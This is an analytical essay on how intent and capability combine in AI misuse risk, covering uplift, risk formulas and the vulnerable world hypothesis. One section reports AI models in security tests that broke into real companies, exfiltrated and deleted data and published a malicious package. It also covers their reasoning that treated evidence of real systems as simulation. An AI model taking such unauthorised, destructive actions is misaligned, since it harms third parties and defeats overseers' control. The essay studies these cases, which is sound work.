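# How malicious intent and AI capability combine to determine misuse risk

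## What misuse, intent, capability and uplift mean

AI misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes by building, altering or using an AI system. It requires someone who wants the harm, or who accepts it in order to get something else, and a system that helps cause it. An estimate of the risk must therefore account for both people's intent and what AI enables them to do. Authors define these terms differently.

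A security engineer who knows a hospital's computer network could break into it within a day but has no wish to. A former employee who also knows the network would like to see the hospital's systems fail but cannot write code. Without AI, neither is much of a threat. The former employee would have to spend years learning to hack, find a skilled accomplice or buy help from criminals, and these options take time, cost money or risk exposure. An AI system that writes attack code, explains the errors and tries again changes very little for the engineer, but it makes an attack easier for the former employee, provided that they can get access to the system and its safeguards (refusals, filters, identity checks) do not stop them.

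*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) includes a scenario in which low-skill people acquire attack abilities that used to require high skill. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has made a similar argument about biological attacks in an essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). He wrote that most individual attackers are disturbed people, and that the unskilled among them might gain the most from AI. He also acknowledged that many terrorists are fairly well educated, so unskilled attackers are not the only ones to consider.

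### Misuse, accident, misalignment and structural harm

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage et al., 2018) covers intended harms, whereas most writing on the social effects of AI at that time dealt with unintended ones, such as those from biased algorithms. It defines malicious use loosely, as all practices that aim to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society. The attacker may use an AI system against a victim or attack an AI system on which the victim relies. Brundage and colleagues judge harm from the victim's point of view, so an official who uses AI to track dissidents can fall under the definition even if the official sees the work as keeping order. They exclude indirect effects such as mass unemployment, as well as harms that arise between parties none of whom is malicious, such as rival developers who cut corners on safety.

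"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018) describes AI as dual-use, meaning that it can be used for both beneficial and harmful ends. Software that searches programs for flaws helps defenders and intruders alike, and a drone that delivers parcels need not differ much from one that delivers explosives. Nobody can identify misuse from the technology alone, so the definition has to include the person's aim.

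A year later Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, observed that analysts had come to sort AI risks into misuse and accidents. An accident is harm from a system that behaves in a way nobody intended, such as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and crashes. They thought this division was incomplete and added structural harm, which comes from the way a technology changes the situation in which people compete and decide. They distinguished the three by whose behaviour would have to change to prevent the harm. Misuse could be prevented by changing the malicious person's motives, incentives or access, and an accident by an engineer being more careful or more competent. Changing any one person would barely reduce the risk of structural harm. Their example is the European railway system of 1914. On one contested account of the First World War, interlocking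 timetables forced states to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped to spread the war, although the railways worked as designed and nobody misused them.

An event can have more than one kind of cause. In 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed someone, and commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad compared with its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive. The crash was an accident, but better engineering alone would not have addressed the pressure on the engineers.

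This scheme had no separate category for misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that its user did not give it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, gives misalignment its own category. It sorts risks into four areas by which actor, if any, has bad intent. In misuse the adversary is the user, and in misalignment it is the AI system, which knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. Harm that the system causes unknowingly counts as a mistake, and structural risks are the fourth area. The paper warns that the areas overlap. For instance, a misaligned system might recruit a malicious person to help it copy itself out of the developer's control.

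Their definition of misuse is narrower than the one at the start of this section because it covers only users who act against the developer's wishes. That suits a company protecting its own product, but it leaves out developers who build systems to do harm, and an estimate of the whole risk has to include them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides risks more coarsely into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and counts both unreliable systems and loss of control as malfunctions.

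Solving misalignment would not solve misuse, because a system that faithfully does what its user wants will also help a user who wants to cause harm. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, although they think alignment without this side effect is possible in principle.

### Kinds of intent

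A person has intent if they aim to cause harm, or if they pursue another goal while accepting that it will harm others. Malice is the narrower case in which the person wants the harm itself. In the literature, "malicious use" covers more than malice, because it includes fraudsters who want money and would be content to get it without causing suffering.

An extortionist who locks a hospital's files needs victims who can pay, and has a reason to stop when the likely takings no longer justify the expense or the risk of prison. Ideological attackers want political or religious change, and for them harm may be a way to get attention or, where they hate the victims, the goal itself. States spy, sabotage and censor through paid staff, with budgets that few criminals can match, but they also have territory and trade to lose if the victim retaliates. Criminal groups and attackers associated with states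 both use general-purpose AI in their operations, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A threat that deters one kind of attacker may not deter another. For example, the threat of prison means little to someone who does not expect to survive the attack.

Recklessness is a borderline case of intent. A reckless person foresees that harm may follow and goes ahead anyway, without aiming at it. Strictly, this falls short of intent and any resulting harm is an accident, though the person can still be to blame. As the foreseen harm approaches certainty, the difference between recklessness and intent disappears, and going ahead amounts to accepting the harm.

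### Capability, access, reach and uplift

Capability is what a person, a system or the two together can carry out. The system's capability is the easiest of these to test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that in one competition, an AI agent (a system that uses tools to work through many steps without a person directing each one) identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. What a particular person could do with that agent depends on whether they know what to request and can spot a wrong answer, and on their money, equipment and patience. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) note in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that in biology and chemistry, better performance on an information task does not establish success in a laboratory. The gap between test performance and practical results is smaller in purely digital work, and it shrinks as agents take over more of the steps.

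Access is whether a given person can use a given system, and under what conditions. A developer can keep a model to itself or restrict it to vetted users. Once the developer publishes the model's parameters, making it an open-weight model, it can no longer control who uses the model or recall it. Users can also remove the safeguards more easily and run the model where nobody monitors them.

Reach is the number of people, machines or institutions that one act through a system can affect. It depends on two properties defined by Brundage and colleagues, efficiency and scalability. A system is efficient if, once trained, it completes a task faster or more cheaply than a human could. It is scalable if more computing power or more copies let it complete many more instances of the task. Their example is spear phishing, which is fraud by messages written for one particular victim. Researching each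 victim used to take skilled labour. If AI does the research, more people can attempt the fraud, existing fraudsters can attempt it more often, and victims who were not worth the effort become worth targeting. Reach and capability need not rise together, since a system that writes passable letters by the million has modest ability but enormous reach.

Uplift is the increase in what a person can do with AI over what the same person could do without it. The ability without it is the baseline. Since nobody can attempt the same task for the first time twice, researchers compare similar groups, one with AI and one with conventional sources and tools. For a task that people either complete or fail,

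uplift = (share who succeed with AI) − (share who succeed at the baseline).

How large an uplift appears depends on how it is reported and what it is compared with. In a hypothetical study, 2 in 100 novices succeed with a web search and 6 in 100 with AI. The uplift is four percentage points, and the success rate has also tripled. Experts who go from 80 to 84 in 100 gain the same four points, but their success rate rises by only 5%. The novices' uplift might look larger if the comparison group had no tools, and it might vanish if that group had last year's open-weight model.

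Ignoring the baseline has misled readers. In June 2023 a preprint described an exercise in which students at MIT got a chatbot to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens and give instructions for making them, and policymakers took notice. But as Goldstein and Sastry pointed out in *The PPOu Framework* (2024), the exercise included no comparison with other tools such as Google. It therefore could not show that the chatbot had added anything. Follow-up studies that did measure uplift had less clear-cut results. The models in all this work have long since been overtaken, but the objection applies to any test without a comparison group.

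### Two hard cases

A curious student might set an AI agent to look for flaws in a popular program and leave it to experiment overnight. If by morning it has produced a working exploit, which is code that uses a flaw to get into other people's machines, the student and the agent together have a serious capability, most of it the agent's. There is no misuse yet, because there is no intent and no harm. If the student then tries the code on a stranger's server, knowing that it will get in, this is misuse without malice, because the student has accepted the harm of the break-in. If the student instead posts the code online and a criminal uses it, the misuse is the criminal's and the student has been reckless. The capability is the same in all three cases. The records of the first night are also the same, and they would look much like a criminal's, which leaves the student's intent in doubt. The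 same doubt arises in biological research.

The other case is real, and no person intended the harm. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, disclosed that the company's Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident in September and analysed the first three more closely. In each test, the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in the test environment, which an outside partner had built, left the connection open. One model, Claude Opus 4.7, attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.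 Another, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security vendor's database.

This was not misuse, which requires a person with intent, because the testers had asked only for an attack on a made-up machine. Whether it was an accident or misalignment is harder to decide, and Anthropic changed its mind. In July the company called the incidents closer to operational failures, since the models' written reasoning regularly referred to the internet as a simulation. It then reran Mythos 5 from various points in the record with the evidence edited. Stronger signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change its actions. Only unambiguous evidence stopped it.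 Anthropic concluded that the models showed two kinds of misalignment, biased reasoning (reading the evidence so as to justify carrying on) and recklessness. That fits the scheme of Shah and colleagues, who separate misalignment from mistakes by what the system knew and count a learned bias as a kind of knowing.

A problem in the supply chain for evaluations may be part of the explanation for the incidents, but it cannot be all of it. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (2026) points to this problem because all four tests came from the same partner, and Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. But Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions on the live internet in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In that test, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*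 (2026), the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

The incidents are evidence about the capability part of misuse risk. Models working alone for between 10 and 34 hours got into real systems. How many people would want to direct models to do this is a separate question, as is whether those people could access the capability. The tests ran without the usual cyber safeguards, and Anthropic found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked the three main incidents.

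### Three kinds of evidence

Goldstein and Sastry divide the evidence about a given misuse of a given system into plausibility, performance and observed use. Plausibility means that the system can do the thing at least once. Developers usually test it by red-teaming, in which testers act as adversaries, and they can do so before release. Success at a similar but harmless task may be enough to show plausibility. The 2026 incidents are unusually vivid evidence of this kind. However, a single success does not show whether the system is reliable or cheap enough to be worth an attacker's while. Failure is also hard to interpret, because a better prompt, an extra tool or a second attempt might have revealed the ability. Because of this difficulty, which Goldstein and Sastry call the capability elicitation problem, red-teaming can never fully prove a system harmless.

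Performance is how well, how reliably and at what cost the system does the job. Researchers measure it with benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions), experiments, uplift studies and models of an attacker's costs. In one field experiment, Kreps and Kriner sent 7,132 US state legislators letters written either by people or by a language model, and the legislators answered the model's letters only a few percent less often. Someone who wanted to fake public opinion would therefore lose little by automating the work. But such results only approximate real misuse, because the participants are volunteers rather than attackers, and researchers cannot ethically give a new model to a propaganda agency to see how the agency uses it. Attackers may also have a version of the model that lacks the guardrails present in the tested version.

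Observed use is what people actually do with the system. Companies monitor their users, journalists and other investigators follow public traces, and analysts compare recorded incidents. Observed use is the most direct evidence about intent, and it can correct bad guesses about who the attackers will be. In the 1980s, US government analysts feared that publishing the source code for encryption would let the Soviets into American networks, but the threat that emerged was criminals hiding their activities. Because attackers conceal what they do, the cases that come to light may differ systematically from the rest, and collecting more of them does not necessarily remove the bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds many documented cases of AI-generated content being used in scams, fraud and blackmail, but little systematic data on how common or severe they are. Past use is also an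 uncertain guide to future use, because people who ignored one model may take up its successor.

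## Ways to combine intent and capability in one estimate

In 1958 the political scientist J. David Singer published an equation for how governments judge one another:

threat perception = estimated capability × estimated intent.

Singer was writing about Cold War disarmament. The equation describes the danger a government sees in a rival, which may be larger or smaller than the danger the rival actually poses. *Rethinking Threat* (Vandepeer, 2011) finds that British and American intelligence agencies had assessed threats by these two factors well before 1958, and credits Singer with putting them into a memorable form. Analysts collect evidence about what an opponent can do and what it wants, and judge the two together. Vandepeer does not suggest that they literally multiply them.

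Greenhough points out in *The origin of threat assessment* that, under the equation, eliminating either capability or intent reduces a threat to zero. Singer proposed reducing capability by having states hand their weapons to the United Nations. According to Greenhough, the Cold War threat ended instead because the intent disappeared when the Soviet Union fell. Later writers have added factors. In *Terrorist Threat Analysis*, Williams (2009) multiplies capability and intent by an adversary's authority to attack a particular target in a particular way.

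Security planners use a related formula, risk = threat × vulnerability × impact. *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (Ezell, Bennett and colleagues, 2010) defines each term as a quantity that analysts could in principle estimate. Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that an attack succeeds if it occurs, and impact is the loss if it succeeds. Their product is the expected loss, which is the average over many imagined repetitions of the same year. Capability has no term of its own but affects all three. A more capable attacker is more likely to try, since few people attempt what they think they cannot do, and also succeeds more often and does more damage. Intent mainly affects the probability of an attack, though it also affects the choice of target and so the loss.

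Multiplying intent by capability means that, in the words of the political scientist Richard Betts, whom Vandepeer quotes, "if either one is zero, the threat is zero". By this rule, without AI, neither the security engineer, who lacks the wish to attack the hospital, nor the former employee, who lacks the skill, is a threat.

Multiplication also makes the value of reducing one factor depend on the size of the other. If an analyst rates capability at 8 and intent at 1, on scales that start at zero, the product is 8. Lowering capability by one point reduces the product to 7, while lowering intent by one point reduces it to 0. If the analyst had added the ratings instead, either change would have reduced the total from 9 to 8. With proportional cuts, the two factors matter equally, because halving either one halves the product. These calculations assume that the ratings behave like real quantities.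 If intent runs from 1 to 5, the product can never reach zero, and a 4 may not represent twice as much intent as a 2. Countable quantities avoid this problem.

### Counting attackers, attempts and deaths

For harm over a year, the product expands to

expected harm = number of actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × damage per success.

A hypothetical AI system has 1,000,000 users, and 1 in 100,000 of them tries to kill people once a year. If 1% of attempts succeed and each success kills 50 people, the expected toll is 10 attackers × 1 attempt × 0.01 × 50 = 5 deaths a year. If a better model doubled each attacker's number of attempts, chance of success and deaths per success, the expected toll would be 10 × 2 × 0.02 × 100 = 40 deaths a year.

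| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People who try | 10 | 10 |
| Attempts per person per year | 1 | 2 |
| Chance of success per attempt | 1% | 2% |
| Deaths per success | 50 | 100 |
| Expected successes per year | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Expected deaths per year | 5 | 40 |

Three doublings multiply the death toll by eight. A developer who tested only the chance of success would have seen one doubling and missed most of the increase. If the share of users who want to kill also doubled, the toll would reach 80.

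*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025) is the most detailed attempt to estimate these factors for AI misuse. It models nine cyberattack scenarios and estimates the yearly economic damage from each. The attackers range from amateurs who send fraudulent emails to the most capable states, which spy on governments and defence firms. The scenarios in between cover data theft, password theft, attacks that overload a service, ransomware against small and large companies, and sabotage of small and large infrastructure sites.

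The baseline figures, for attackers who get negligible help from AI, came from security companies, government agencies, police and the press. An expert reviewed each scenario. The team divided every attack into stages and calculated its chance of success by multiplying the chances of getting through each stage, given success at the previous one.

Estimating the effect of AI was harder, since nobody has data linking test scores to the number of successful crimes. The team used two benchmarks, Cybench (40 hacking puzzles) and BountyBench (40 flaws from real software). They asked how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system able to solve tasks up to a given difficulty. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts invited answered for one scenario, ransomware against small companies. They gave estimates with ranges, discussed their disagreements and then estimated again. For the other scenarios,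 the team had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five invented experts, and one human expert checked for implausible values. The team then repeatedly drew random values from the estimated ranges and multiplied them to produce a spread of possible damage for each scenario.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of autumn 2025 raised expected damage above the baseline, most of all for amateur phishing. Estimated damage fell in the other two, espionage by top-level states and ransomware against large companies. The language model's explanation was that AI tools would hinder or mislead skilled attackers. But its ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline ranges, which lowers the average when the baseline includes a small chance of very large damage. The falls are therefore weak evidence that AI makes those attackers less dangerous.

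Murray and colleagues also divided the change in each scenario among the four factors, in proportion to the logarithm of how much each had grown or shrunk. By this method, the three factors that double in the worked example would each account for a third of the increase. No single factor dominated across the scenarios. A factor that drove the increase in one could have a trivial or even negative effect in another, though attempts per actor were never the largest contributor. The explanations generated by the language model for this included a greater risk of detection and a lack of infrastructure. AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or strong attackers more than weak ones.

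The paper advises against using its exact numbers for decisions, and the one scenario estimated by both people and the language model supports that caution. The model's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its figures for quantities such as damage were up to 70% lower. The human experts also expected a far larger increase in total risk, in places more than ten times larger. The seven-out-of-nine result therefore rests largely on one language model's estimates, and the size of the increases may be too low. The researchers think the results can still help with comparisons, such as which defences to put first. AI systems have also improved since, and estimated damage rose well above the 2025 level when the researchers assumed a system that could solve all the benchmark tasks.

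Two other simplifications raise the estimate. The scenarios leave out improvements in defence, and they assume that every attacker has full use of the AI system's dangerous abilities. Murray and colleagues suggest accounting for access with another factor, the probability that an attacker gets past the safeguards. In the worked example, that factor should apply only to the 35 deaths that AI adds, because attackers stopped by the safeguards can still try without AI. If one attacker in five gets through, the expected toll is 5 + 0.2 × 35 = 12 deaths a year.

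### Why Anthropic's misuse score adds

Anthropic's AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES) also combines intent, capability and harm, but by addition. It adds up scores for the actor's threat profile, how much the AI model contributed to the harm requested, and the observed or potential impact, giving a total between 0 and 100. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) introduced ARiES in June 2026 and applied it to 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity.

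The score is meant to show which actors and techniques most deserve defenders' attention, and two examples show why its designers did not multiply intent by capability. In the first, which is similar to the case of the curious student and the overnight agent, an inexperienced user accidentally produces a working attack tool while experimenting with a coding agent, such as an exploit that can spread from machine to machine. The user has effectively no malicious intent, so multiplying would give a score of zero and defenders would overlook the account. But the model has supplied a dangerous capability, and the company would want to know so that it can add safeguards.

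In the other example, a user clearly intends harm and has built working malware with the model's help, but nobody has found a victim or any sign that the user has deployed it. If the analyst enters zero for impact, multiplying the scores again gives zero, when a warning would be most useful.

Adding the components can rank users differently from multiplying them. In an invented example with each component rated from 0 to 1, the inexperienced user scores 0 for intent, 0.9 for the model's contribution and 0.8 for potential impact, while a petty fraudster scores 0.5 on all three. The inexperienced user ranks higher when the scores are added (1.7 against 1.5), but the fraudster ranks higher when they are multiplied (0.125 against 0).

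Both examples enter a zero where the analyst has no evidence, but the true value is rarely zero. The inexperienced user might have a 2% chance of deciding to use the exploit or of leaking it to someone who will. An estimate of expected harm would multiply that 2% by the harm the exploit could do, and the result might still be large. The examples are therefore a stronger argument against multiplying crude ratings than against multiplication itself. But an analyst who has hundreds of accounts and knows little about the people behind them will struggle to produce a credible figure like 2%. Adding the ratings is then a sensible way to keep a zero on one factor from hiding a high rating on the other.

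Adding produces a total that no longer measures harm. Guru and colleagues accept this, and describe their scores as measures of how concerning a case is, not as predictions that an attack will succeed. A score of 80 does not mean twice the expected damage of a score of 40, and summing the scores of all accounts does not give the damage a model will do in a year. Someone deciding whether to release a model needs an estimate of that yearly damage. According to *Danger Zone*, an overview of terrorism risk assessment from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, statistical decision theory defines risk as the average loss from taking a particular action. In the worked example, releasing the better model leads to 40 expected deaths a year and holding it back leads to 5, a comparison that a ranking of suspicious accounts could not provide.

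### When the factors depend on each other

Multiplying averages gives the wrong answer if the factors are correlated. Suppose that half of all attempts are small attacks, which succeed 1.9% of the time and kill 2 people when they do, and half are large attacks, which succeed 0.1% of the time and kill 98. The average chance of success is 1% and the average toll is 50, so multiplying the averages for ten attempts a year gives 5 expected deaths, as before. The correct figure is 0.68, because the deadlier attacks are much less likely to succeed.

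In *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, Cox (2008) lists the neglect of correlations among the three factors as one of the formula's basic faults. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, Brown and Cox (2011) add that these correlations can even cause the formula to rank larger risks below smaller ones, so an agency that follows the ranking would protect the wrong places. Such correlations are common among real attackers. RAND's *Terrorism Net Assessment* observes that large, concentrated groups tend to have both the will and the means for very harmful attacks, while scattered individuals may reach targets more easily but have less capability and commitment.

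Careful definitions remove part of this problem. Ezell and colleagues define the consequence as the loss given a successful attack, so the average has to cover successful attacks only. In the example, 19 out of 20 successful attacks are small and a successful attack kills 6.8 people on average, so 10 × 0.01 × 6.8 gives the correct 0.68. Multiplying the factors is correct as long as each one is conditional on those before it. But the inputs become harder to estimate, because data on successful attacks of a particular kind are scarcer than data on attacks in general.

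Definitions help less when attackers react to what defenders do. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) describes a hypothetical attacker who learns how the defender has ranked five possible attacks and avoids the two ranked most likely, which makes the ranking wrong.

In their more worrying example, which does not need a leak, an attacker can carry out only one of two plans. Both sides believe that plan A has a 30% chance of working and plan B a 60% chance, and that either would kill a million people if it worked. The defender can guard heavily against one plan, which cuts its toll to 100,000, or lightly against both, which cuts each toll to 200,000. On these figures the attacker should choose B, so the defender should guard heavily against B. But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work. The attacker then uses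 B 60% of the time and turns to A the other 40%. Guarding only against B now saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives on average, while guarding lightly against both saves 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000. A defender who guards only against B has the original odds right but ignores what the attacker could learn.

Ezell and colleagues had argued that analysts can estimate probabilities from current defences and motives, then re-estimate them whenever the defences change. For instance, they cite an assessment that fitting airliners with countermeasures against shoulder-fired missiles would strongly deter terrorists from attempting such attacks. They concede that it is nearly impossible to tell whether an adversary has noticed a given defence, and propose showing decision-makers the new estimate beside the old one. *Danger Zone* replies to critics like Brown and Cox that attackers can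 exploit a defender's probabilities only if they know them, and that the criticism, if applied consistently, would rule out calculating any probabilities. This reply answers the example of the leaked ranking but not the two-plan example, because that attacker needs to know only whether plan B works.

Brown and Cox recommend choosing the defence that does least badly across all the probabilities the attacker might act on. Game-theory models can represent both sides' choices directly, but they often assume complete information and fully rational players, and *Danger Zone* considers those assumptions a poor description of counterterrorism. For AI misuse, a reasonable compromise is to use the product for a stated set of defences and recalculate it when either side changes its methods, such as when defenders add a safeguard or attackers find a way round one.

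Another objection is that one equation cannot fit every kind of harm. Sienicki and Sienicki, writing about existential risk, argue that a universal formula multiplying capability, access and other factors would hide differences between the ways a catastrophe could come about. Calculating a separate product for each scenario meets much of this objection, and the cyber study used nine scenarios for that reason. The study acknowledges that nine narrow scenarios do not add up to total cyber risk. It also had no good method for attacks that nobody yet attempts. If no amateur has ever attacked the control systems of a uranium plant, the baseline is zero, and multiplying it by any uplift still gives zero. The analyst has to estimate the absolute number of future attackers with no past ones to count.

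### When nobody can measure intent

According to Ezell and colleagues, most analysts agree that the probability of an attack is the hardest term in the security formula to estimate. Intent is harder to observe than equipment such as tanks, because a plan may exist only in someone's head and may change. Vandepeer argues that intelligence agencies developed the pairing of intent and capability to assess states, which are few and clearly defined, and then applied it to shifting groups and individuals with little thought. The bombers who killed 52 people in London in 2005 had home-made explosives and uncertain links to al-Qaeda, so they showed few of the signs that analysts look for in an army.

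The resulting estimates can differ widely. In *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, Downes and Hobbs (2017) found that expert estimates of the yearly probability of a nuclear terrorist attack ranged from one in three billion to more than one in two. They conclude that any such number is misleading because there is no adequate record of past attacks to check it against. They still consider models useful for finding where experts disagree, which shows what to research next.

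People can still disagree about the odds when they describe them in words instead of numbers. In 1951 an American intelligence report called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, meant odds of 65 to 35 in favour, but readers at the State Department took the phrase to mean much lower odds. When Kent asked his co-authors what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Ezell and colleagues use this example to argue for stating probabilities. They add that experts can often say which of two attacks is more likely even when they can't give odds for either.

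The relative increase in risk from AI is also easier to estimate than the absolute increase. In the worked example, AI multiplies expected deaths by eight whether 10 people want to attack or 10,000, because the number of attackers appears in the estimates both before and after AI and cancels out. A researcher can therefore estimate the relative increase without knowing how many people want to attack, provided that AI does not change how many try. The absolute increase still depends on that number. It is 35 deaths a year with 10 attackers and 35,000 with 10,000, which would justify very different precautions.

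### What an average leaves out

Very different dangers can have the same expected toll of five deaths a year. The worked example has ten attempts a year, each with a 1% chance of killing 50 people, so about nine years in ten pass without a death. A 1 in 200,000 chance each year of an attack that kills a million people also averages five deaths a year, but a century of records would almost certainly include no such attack. A government might leave the first danger to the police and still spend heavily to guard against the second.

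Estimates are also least reliable for rare events on this scale. *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (2012) explains that large attacks are so few that the record of them fluctuates widely, and that choosing the wrong statistical model for the extremes can lead to severe underestimates. Murray and colleagues recognise the problem in their own work. An expected value should include catastrophes, but experts who give a best guess and a range have trouble allowing for outcomes far outside that range. Such outcomes matter most when estimating damage per attack.

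They propose modelling the extremes separately and reporting the probability that harm exceeds a given amount. Insurers already work this way. RMS's *Quantifying US Terrorism Risk* reports losses by exceedance probability, so a "100-year loss" of $100 million means a 1% chance in any year of losing at least that much. The two dangers above share an average of five, but the chance of an attack that kills at least 1,000 people is zero for one and 1 in 200,000 a year for the other. The calculation still uses the four factors, but as ranges of possible values, with a separate estimate for the few attackers who would aim for the largest toll.

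## Why a few people who want mass destruction may be enough

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that if a weapon were destructive enough and easy enough to use, a handful of people who wanted to use it could ruin civilisation. His main example is nuclear weapons. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and it later turned out that a bomb needed several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough to make a bomb.

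*How vulnerable is the world?* (Bostrom and van der Merwe, 2021) follows this "easy nukes" story further. Szilard could keep quiet, but other physicists would make the same discovery. A government could ban nuclear research and confiscate glass and batteries, but pieces would remain scattered everywhere and eventually reach people willing to make bombs with them. In the optimistic version, many cities are lost and the survivors live without electricity under strict surveillance. In the pessimistic version, factions fight nuclear wars until nobody can assemble another bomb.

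The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some people would destroy civilisation if they could, even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls them the apocalyptic residual.
2. A technology may become both very destructive and easy for an individual or small group to use.
3. Policing and global governance are too weak to stop every attempt.
4. Devastation therefore becomes extremely likely.

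The residual's motives, according to Bostrom and van der Merwe, could include hatred, nihilism, revenge, extortion and delusions.

Bostrom calls the situation in the third premise the semi-anarchic default condition, and he thinks the world is in it now. In this condition, states cannot watch people closely enough to prevent virtually all crimes by small groups, even crimes that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes. There is also no reliable way to solve global coordination problems. People's motives vary widely, and a few people belong to the residual. A type-1 vulnerability is a technology so destructive and so easy to use that, in this condition, the residual's actions make devastation extremely likely. Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than 50% that lasts over a decade.

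The vulnerable world hypothesis is the broader claim that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless civilisation leaves the semi-anarchic condition. It also covers dangers that don't depend on an apocalyptic residual, such as a weapon that gives an advantage to whichever state strikes first. Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks nobody should be confident it is false.

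### How small chances add up

Let N be the number of people able to carry out such an attack, and p the probability that any one of them tries in a given year. Each person refrains with probability 1 − p. If they all decide independently, the probability that everyone refrains is (1 − p)^N, so

chance of at least one attempt in a year = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

With p at 1 in 10 million, the chance rises quickly as more people become able to attack.

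| People able to attack | Chance of an attempt within a year | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1% | 10% |
| 1 million | 10% | 63% |
| 10 million | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 100 million | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The value of p here is an illustration, not a measurement. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) mentions an earlier model of bioterrorism that used the same figure. Sotos, a physician with the California National Guard, used this arithmetic to estimate how long a technical civilisation is likely to last. If the first attack always ends civilisation, the median survival time is about 0.7 ÷ (N × p) years. To estimate roughly how many people might be able to exploit a dangerous genetic technique, Sotos counted about 180,000 who had published at least five scientific articles on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. *On the Unimportance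 of Superintelligence* (2021) gives each of them a one-in-a-million chance per year of creating a plague that ends civilisation, which makes the median survival time 3.8 years.

That number depends on generous assumptions about the attackers. Sotos concedes that far fewer people engineer organisms than write papers about genetic techniques, and in the model every attack succeeds. If only one attempt in a hundred succeeded, the yearly chance of a successful attack with 100 million capable people would be 10% instead of near certainty. Sotos's probability also includes accidents, and the same arithmetic applies to them. In *Who would destroy the world?*, Émile Torres (2016) imagines 500 people who each have a 1% chance per decade of setting off a doomsday device by mistake. The chance that at least one of them does so within the decade is 99%.

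When N is large, reducing the number of people with destructive wishes helps little. Bostrom and van der Merwe point out that halving the residual would not halve the risk from easy nukes, because one remaining person could be enough. With 100 million capable people, halving p only lowers the yearly chance of an attempt from over 99.9% to 99.3%, and p would have to fall about a hundredfold to bring that chance down to 10%. But with 1 million capable people, halving p cuts the chance from 10% to 5%. Their point therefore applies much less when an attempt is unlikely to begin with.

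The estimate also depends on attempts being independent, but people copy one another, so attempts may arrive in waves. If 100 million people make an average of ten attempts a year, but in waves of ten, there is an average of one wave a year, and the chance of at least one attempt in a given year falls to 63%. Copying might also increase the total number of attempts, which would raise that chance again.

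Uncertainty about p has a similar effect. Suppose an analyst thinks p is equally likely to be 2 in 10 million or practically zero, because people who talk about ending the world might never act on it. The average is still 1 in 10 million. For 1 million capable people, the chance of an attempt hardly changes, at 9%, but for 100 million it drops from near certainty to 50%. Uncertainty about a single value of p that applies to everyone therefore makes survival more likely. Sotos suggests that allowing p to vary around its average can only shorten a civilisation's expected survival, which is right when p differs between people, since one fully determined person is enough.

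### Who would want it

Bostrom and van der Merwe infer from the diversity of human character that there is a residual of people who want mass destruction. Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) argue similarly in *Existential Terrorism* that among 8 billion people, at least a handful will almost certainly decide that exterminating humanity is the answer to their problems. This reasoning is plausible, but it gives no figure for p, and some of those people would never act.

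One objection is that most terrorists have limited aims. Torres notes that the Irish Republican Army could not have reclaimed Northern Ireland by annihilating humanity, and that the Islamic State wanted to rule the Middle East. North Korea's leaders would lose control of their territory if a nuclear winter destroyed the world's harvests. Attackers like these may kill many people, but they can achieve their aims only if society survives.

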